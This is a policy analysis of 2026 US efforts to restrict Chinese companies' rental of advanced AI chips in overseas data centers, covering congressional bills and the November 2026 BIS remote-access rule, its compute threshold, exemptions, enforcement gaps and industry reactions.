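Supporters then tried to attach the remote access measure to the annual defense bill. In a June 2026 letter, more than 20 former officials, security experts and heads of advocacy groups asked Congress to include it and four other measures on AI and chips, according to FDD Action's *National Security Experts Urge Congress to Include AI Export Control Provisions* (2026). In July Senate leaders chose three of the five for their package of amendments and left remote access out. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item on the website of the Office of Sen. Jim Banks, lists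 the three as the AI Overwatch Act, which restricts chip sales to China, the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment and the Chip Security Act on tracking chips.

On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chairman of the Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach three export-control bills to the defense bill, as Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The most prominent of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would require Commerce to certify before licensing less advanced AI chips that the exports will not facilitate remote access by unauthorized parties, according to a July summary from the Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026). This condition applies to hardware sales and is much narrower than a general power over rentals. The Remote Access Security Act had still not passed the Senate.

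### The argument over controlling rentals

Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, gave the House the simplest case for the bill: "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either." Tan notes that autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions can require physical chips, which renters don't have. But Huizenga's comparison holds for training, where a rented chip is as useful as an owned one, and BIS justified the chip controls largely by what China could do with models trained on the chips.

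Another objection is that the rentals are too small to matter. Tan writes that INF Tech's 2,300 chips are enough to adapt an advanced model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new frontier model. That may be right about INF Tech, but Tan also writes that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on chips in Southeast Asia. A rule could exempt small tenants and still cover the larger ones that worry its supporters.

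Nvidia makes the best-known commercial argument against restrictions. It says access to American computing power keeps foreign developers in the American ecosystem, where they write software for Nvidia's chips and help pay for the next generation of them. Tan makes a strategic argument that rental gives Washington leverage, because it can restrict access if Chinese AI becomes more threatening. Washington can use that leverage only once, so Tan argues that restricting access early would give it up for a small gain.

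Advocates of controls answer that the rented chips meanwhile give Chinese companies time to catch up. Cutting off access later also has a limited effect. It stops a company's next training run, but the company keeps any model it has already moved to China and can run it on Chinese chips. Waiting is therefore most attractive to someone who expects the important models to come later. Supporters of controls also say that rentals weaken Washington's current bargaining position, because a license to buy Nvidia's H200 is worth less to Beijing if Chinese companies can rent the newer Blackwell chips.

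Rental might also let the United States see what Chinese developers are doing. Tan points out that cloud companies generally say they do not monitor customers' work, but they have the technical means, and US surveillance law allows the government to collect intelligence on foreigners abroad from American providers. But Chinese companies probably prefer data centers in third countries for this reason, and the argument supports letting them rent in Texas much better than it supports letting them rent from a Malaysian owner. It also conflicts with Tan's view that both routes should close together, because closing only the foreign route would push tenants toward American data centers, where intelligence agencies would want them.

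### Would customers switch to Huawei?

The 2021 warning that customers would leave for foreign clouds was a good objection to the KYC proposal, because the proposal applied only to American providers. The objection is weaker against the Remote Access Security Act, which would apply based on the chips a cloud uses and so would also cover a Malaysian or Japanese cloud full of Nvidia hardware. To avoid the bill, a customer would need a cloud that runs on chips outside US jurisdiction, which in practice means chips from Huawei and other Chinese suppliers.

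China did not have enough domestic chips in 2026 to replace the ones its companies rent. By ChinaTalk's rough estimates, if Chinese developers lost access to rented chips, they would have to more than double the country's stock of domestic chips to compensate, even if demand did not grow. They are also willing to pay a premium for leased Blackwell chips, which they would have little reason to do if equivalent Chinese chips were available in large numbers.

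Tan worries more about the data centers than about their Chinese tenants. If American rules make Nvidia chips troublesome to own, operators in Southeast Asia may buy Chinese chips and in time adopt Chinese technical standards. In May 2026, however, Chinese suppliers faced a severe shortage of AI chips for export, and any chip Huawei sold to Malaysia would be one fewer for customers at home. The risk is greater in the longer term, as analysts expect the region's market for data center space to grow 42 percent faster than the rest of the world's over the next five to seven years.

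Tan also warns that controls could speed up Beijing's drive for self-sufficiency. They might, but it is hard to say by how much, because Beijing was already requiring technology companies to use more domestic chips and considering limits on chip imports while rental was still legal. The 2026 evidence suggests that a ban would have deprived Chinese developers of much computing power for some years. The argument that domestic chips would replace foreign ones applies mainly to the period after that.

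### Enforcement and retaliation

A rule that distinguishes dangerous training from ordinary business would make providers inspect what their customers run. According to Tan, a customer can defeat such checks by splitting a training run among several data centers, renting through anonymous shell companies or hiding its location with a virtual private network. One answer is to regulate by chip type and computing power. A provider always knows how many Blackwell chips it has leased to a customer, and streaming video or storing office files does not require thousands of them. The provider would still have to find out who owns the customer, which can take a lot of work, as the Malaysian and Singaporean companies in the reported cases show.

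BIS may also lack the people to enforce a new set of controls. Tan cites assessments by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that BIS is already stretched thin checking hardware shipments. He suggests that BIS review only clusters large enough to train frontier models and begin with customers already on the Entity List. This would reduce the workload considerably, because a few large companies account for many of the known leases. But much of the vetting would then fall to cloud providers, including foreign ones that BIS would still have to supervise.

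Host countries would lose revenue and would probably resent American rules for data centers on their soil. China could do more damage by retaliating. When the United States extended export controls to the majority-owned subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies in 2025, Beijing responded with sweeping limits on rare earths, which US tariffs also helped provoke. Both sides suspended these measures for a year, but China still makes 93 percent of the world's magnets, which American weapons makers need. In July 2026, the Chinese embassy objected to the three chip bills, and its spokesman, Liu Chang, warned against "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Supporters of the Remote Access Security Act can reply that it would give Washington its own threat to bargain with, since BIS would not have to use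 the new power at once.

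## What does the November 2026 rule require, and what does it leave open?

The Commerce Department restricted remote access in November 2026 without waiting for Congress. The press had reported in August that BIS was reviewing how Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips abroad, and tenants reportedly rushed to reserve capacity. Megaspeed, the Singaporean company whose chips Alibaba has used, was suspected of selling remote access to Chinese companies, according to McQue's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia and says some of the chips may have gone to China. Selling remote access would generally have been lawful, but sending the chips to China without a license would be smuggling. US officials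 also suspected that China had recruited a former Megaspeed executive partly to influence Nvidia, according to a *New York Times* report cited in ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). Beijing rejected the claims. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive days before the rule came out.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, but the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president, and the Treasury Department ordered and drafted it, according to BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the government's new term for AI, under a recent executive order.) *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US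 think tank, who had never seen another agency write a BIS rule. This does not change the rule's legal force, but BIS now has to interpret and enforce a text that others drafted.

Johnson reports that Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) to issue the rule without the usual round of public comment beforehand. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, the day it appeared in the Federal Register. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS may then revise the rule.

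### What needs a license

The rule adds an end-use control, § 744.24 of the EAR, rather than declaring that renting out a chip is an export. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2026) requires a supplier to get a license if it knows that the chips will go into a data center that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another D:5 country. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). BIS will review applications case by case, but large training clusters will probably struggle to get approval, since the rule's stated aim is to stop such companies from training advanced models.

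The rule depends on where a data center's tenant has its headquarters. It targets data centers in places like Malaysia, Japan and Australia. Johnson describes it as covering data centers in countries under a US arms embargo, but those countries already could not freely import the chips.

Suppose again that a Malaysian company orders Nvidia chips and plans to lease them to a developer in Beijing. If the seller knows of the plan and the lease exceeds the limit, the seller needs a license. If the Malaysian company starts with local customers and signs the Beijing developer a year later, the Malaysian company needs one. Although the chips don't move, the change of end use counts as an in-country transfer, which BIS has always had the power to regulate. BIS can therefore control the owner's decision to lease to a Chinese customer without formally withdrawing the 2009 opinion. Morrison Foerster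 notes that the control applies even to an owner who had no part in the original sale. Suppliers also can't avoid it by building the chips into a foreign-made server, because the EAR's usual allowance for products with little US content does not apply.

The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks products for online shoppers or videos for social media users, because BIS does not consider them a comparable security threat. This could matter a great deal to ByteDance, which needs many chips to recommend videos on TikTok and is one of the largest known tenants of data centers abroad. But the same chips can be used at other times to train a language model, so a data center operator relying on the exemption would have to find out what its tenant runs or take the tenant's word for it.

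A second control covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher than normal risk of diversion. Shipping advanced chips there now requires a license, whoever the tenants are. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier reports the transactions, which Stan says it must do monthly. The exemption covers only this second control, so an American cloud company could bring chips into Malaysia without a license for the destination but would still need one under § 744.24 to lease a large cluster to Alibaba.

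BIS justified the five-country control as a measure against smuggling, but it should also help BIS oversee rentals. Unlike Section 744.24, the control applies regardless of what the supplier knows about the tenants, so BIS will see most large orders from non-American operators in those countries before the chips arrive. It can ask who will use the chips and write conditions on remote access into the license. Before November, Malaysian operators could import chips with no such conditions. Japan and Australia, where Datasection put its Blackwell chips, are not on the list, though the Secretary of Commerce can add countries.

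The rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and makes it harder for chip designers in the affected countries to have foreign factories produce advanced chips for them without a license. But it keeps the part of the AI Diffusion Rule that § 744.24 depends on, which gives the US worldwide jurisdiction over advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Morrison Foerster considers this a major development. Most of Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, so without that jurisdiction a Taiwanese server maker might have been able to supply a Malaysian data center without being subject to the EAR.

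### How many chips is 12 million TPP?

An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. Reaching the limit takes roughly 760 H100s, many more older chips, or fewer newer ones. The last column of the table applies the calculation to the 300 servers that a Chinese developer rented in Malaysia in 2025, assuming eight chips in each. The *Wall Street Journal* did not report which Nvidia chips the servers contained.

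| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to reach the limit | Total TPP of 300 eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 | 11.98 million |
| H100 | about 15,800 | about 760 | about 38 million |
| B200 | about 40,000 | about 300 | about 96 million |

The Malaysian cluster would be four chips under the limit if it used A100s, but about three times the limit if it used H100s. INF Tech's 2,304 Blackwell chips in Jakarta total about 92 million TPP, and the 5,000 B200s in Datasection's July 2025 order total 200 million, so both clusters are well over the limit.

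A tenant just under the limit can still adapt an existing model, answer users' requests or run small experiments. But if its chips ran at 40 percent of full speed, it would need nearly 13 months to complete 10^25 16-bit operations, compared with about seven weeks for INF Tech's cluster. The limit therefore seems reasonably well set to spare small customers while stopping large training runs, although fewer chips will fit under it with each new generation.

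The rule is less clear about whose chips count toward the total. Suppose three unrelated Chinese startups each rent 300 H100s from the same data center. Each uses about 4.7 million TPP, but together they use 14.2 million. The rule's introduction refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another, so it can be read as setting either a limit per customer or a limit for all Chinese customers combined. The word "aggregate" in the threshold could also mean either adding up chips or adding up customers. A limit per customer would let a data center rent all its capacity to small Chinese tenants, while under a combined limit, signing one more small tenant could create a license requirement for the whole group.

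The total also includes "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster defines as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data so that they operate as one. Large clouds often work this way, so an operator with modest Chinese business at each of ten sites could exceed the limit. The firm advises such operators to consider keeping computing power for Chinese-headquartered customers separate. It lists the threshold and how the total is calculated as key issues for public comment.

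### Chips that are already abroad

Chinese companies had rented a lot of capacity before the rule. A data center already providing them with more than the limit must obtain a license within 90 days of the effective date, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". The recommender exemption applies here too. Morrison Foerster also describes a separate 30-day grace period for certain shipments already on their way.

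The stated penalty for existing services is losing access to future chips. This is a serious threat to an operator that plans to buy Nvidia's next generation, but less so to one that intends to run its current chips for five years and then close. BIS would also have a harder legal case against such an operator, because an owner that has served the same Chinese tenant since 2025 has not obviously changed the chips' end use. BIS could still put the operator on the Entity List, which the rule mentions as a possible penalty for foreign companies involved in evasion.

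Tencent does not expect its earlier leases to protect it from the rule. Its president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November that everyone in China would have less advanced computing power "no matter when you actually started leasing or building capacities outside of China", according to ABC News. This was a forecast, made one day before the rule took effect, but Tencent had little reason to alarm its shareholders.

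The rule may also affect companies that have already ended their Chinese contracts. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls its assertions about the legal status of past deployments "contestable". A dispute could arise from the rule's introduction, which describes the existing headquarters test as requiring a license to export advanced chips "for" companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent. If "for" means only that the Chinese company receives the chips, this restates the familiar rule about subsidiaries. If it also covers chips that someone else buys to serve a Chinese company, the chips that Indosat ordered after securing INF Tech as a customer might have needed a license all along.

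The broad reading is hard to reconcile with BIS's earlier statements. BIS said in May 2025 that supplying chips to cloud providers that train models for Chinese companies might need a license if the supplier knew of a weapons or military-intelligence purpose. That condition would have been pointless if every such export already needed a license. The November rule also describes its restrictions on these data centers as new. A company accused over an ordinary commercial rental from 2025 would therefore have a good defense, though it might settle to avoid a long dispute with the agency that licenses its exports.

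### Hidden tenants and split orders

Section 744.24 applies only if the supplier has "knowledge" in the EAR's broad sense. A seller does not violate this control if a tenant has thoroughly deceived it, whereas the headquarters test for buyers imposes strict liability. To keep suppliers from avoiding knowledge by not asking questions, the rule requires data centers, foreign chip factories and exporters to conduct "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for any direct or indirect ownership or control from D:5 countries or Macau. BIS already required similar screening from buyers of H200-class chips in China.

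The layers of companies behind Alibaba's lease and the Malaysian rental show how much work it can take to identify a customer's ultimate parent. On paper, the rule covers both arrangements because it applies based on the ultimate parent and includes indirect access. In practice, a data center has to trace ownership through places that may not publish it. Operators could turn away any customer that will not document its owners, but those with unrented capacity have a reason to accept a plausible story.

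A company can also change its headquarters. If Chinese founders move their startup and its parent company to Singapore, § 744.24 may no longer apply to it, even if most of the engineers stay in Shanghai. BIS could argue that the real headquarters never moved, but it would need evidence of where the company is run.

Splitting an order among data centers is easier than hiding a parent company, but less useful. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of three unconnected data centers, staying under the limit at each while getting 2,100 chips in total. This would work well for answering users' requests or running many separate experiments. Training one large model across all three sites would require constant exchanges of data between them, which would slow training and could turn them into linked data centers. If the sites have different owners and the tenant sets up the connection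 itself, the owners may not know that the combined total exceeds the limit.

### Data centers in the United States

The rule seems to leave open a simpler option, in which a Beijing developer rents from a Texas data center whose chips have never left the United States. Section 744.24 applies to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, and a domestic sale to a Texas operator is none of these. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the rule "materially narrows" BIS's old position on cloud computing without entirely overturning it. The service is still not an export, so BIS has no transaction to license when both the chips and their owner are in the United States. The older limits on US persons who knowingly support weapons programs or military intelligence still apply in that case.

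Supporters of the Remote Access Security Act can cite this gap as a reason to pass the bill, which would let BIS license the access itself. For now, the rule is stricter on an American cloud company's data center in Johor than on its data center in Dallas. US officials may accept this because they can supervise the Dallas site much more easily. But the location of the chips makes little difference if the danger lies in the models that Chinese companies train, as the rule's reasoning suggests.

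### Enforcement and first reactions

BIS will have to process applications from existing data centers before the February deadline, along with new applications for five countries, and judge each one individually. Auditors had already said that hardware checks were stretching the bureau. The exemption for American companies reduces the number of applications, and the due diligence duty shifts much of the investigation to the industry, but neither gives BIS more staff to visit data centers and compare customer lists with the actual users.

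The rule also puts pressure on host governments. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, further license requirements for chips or a lower status in the US export control system. Malaysia's trade ministry said in 2025 that data centers were free to make their own commercial decisions. If the government keeps to that policy, US officials might see it as tolerating evasion, even if the country's companies break no local law.

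Chinese companies expect the rule to hurt them. ABC News reports that Lau said it "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training schedule for Tencent's next models. Alibaba warned that it might have to change some of its plans for overseas data centers but was still assessing the effects. James Chai, a researcher at the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, said the rule would cut off a huge portion of Chinese companies' computing power. In October, before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, projected that remote access could supply about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027, which is close to ChinaTalk's estimate for 2026.

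Nvidia said it was "no longer shipping" chips including the H200, even though Washington had approved some sales to China. Chinese developers could lose a legal source of chips at home as renting abroad becomes harder. Data center owners and their lenders also reacted before BIS had to enforce anything. The reported attempts to sell chips and the halted loans came more than two months before the deadline for existing services.
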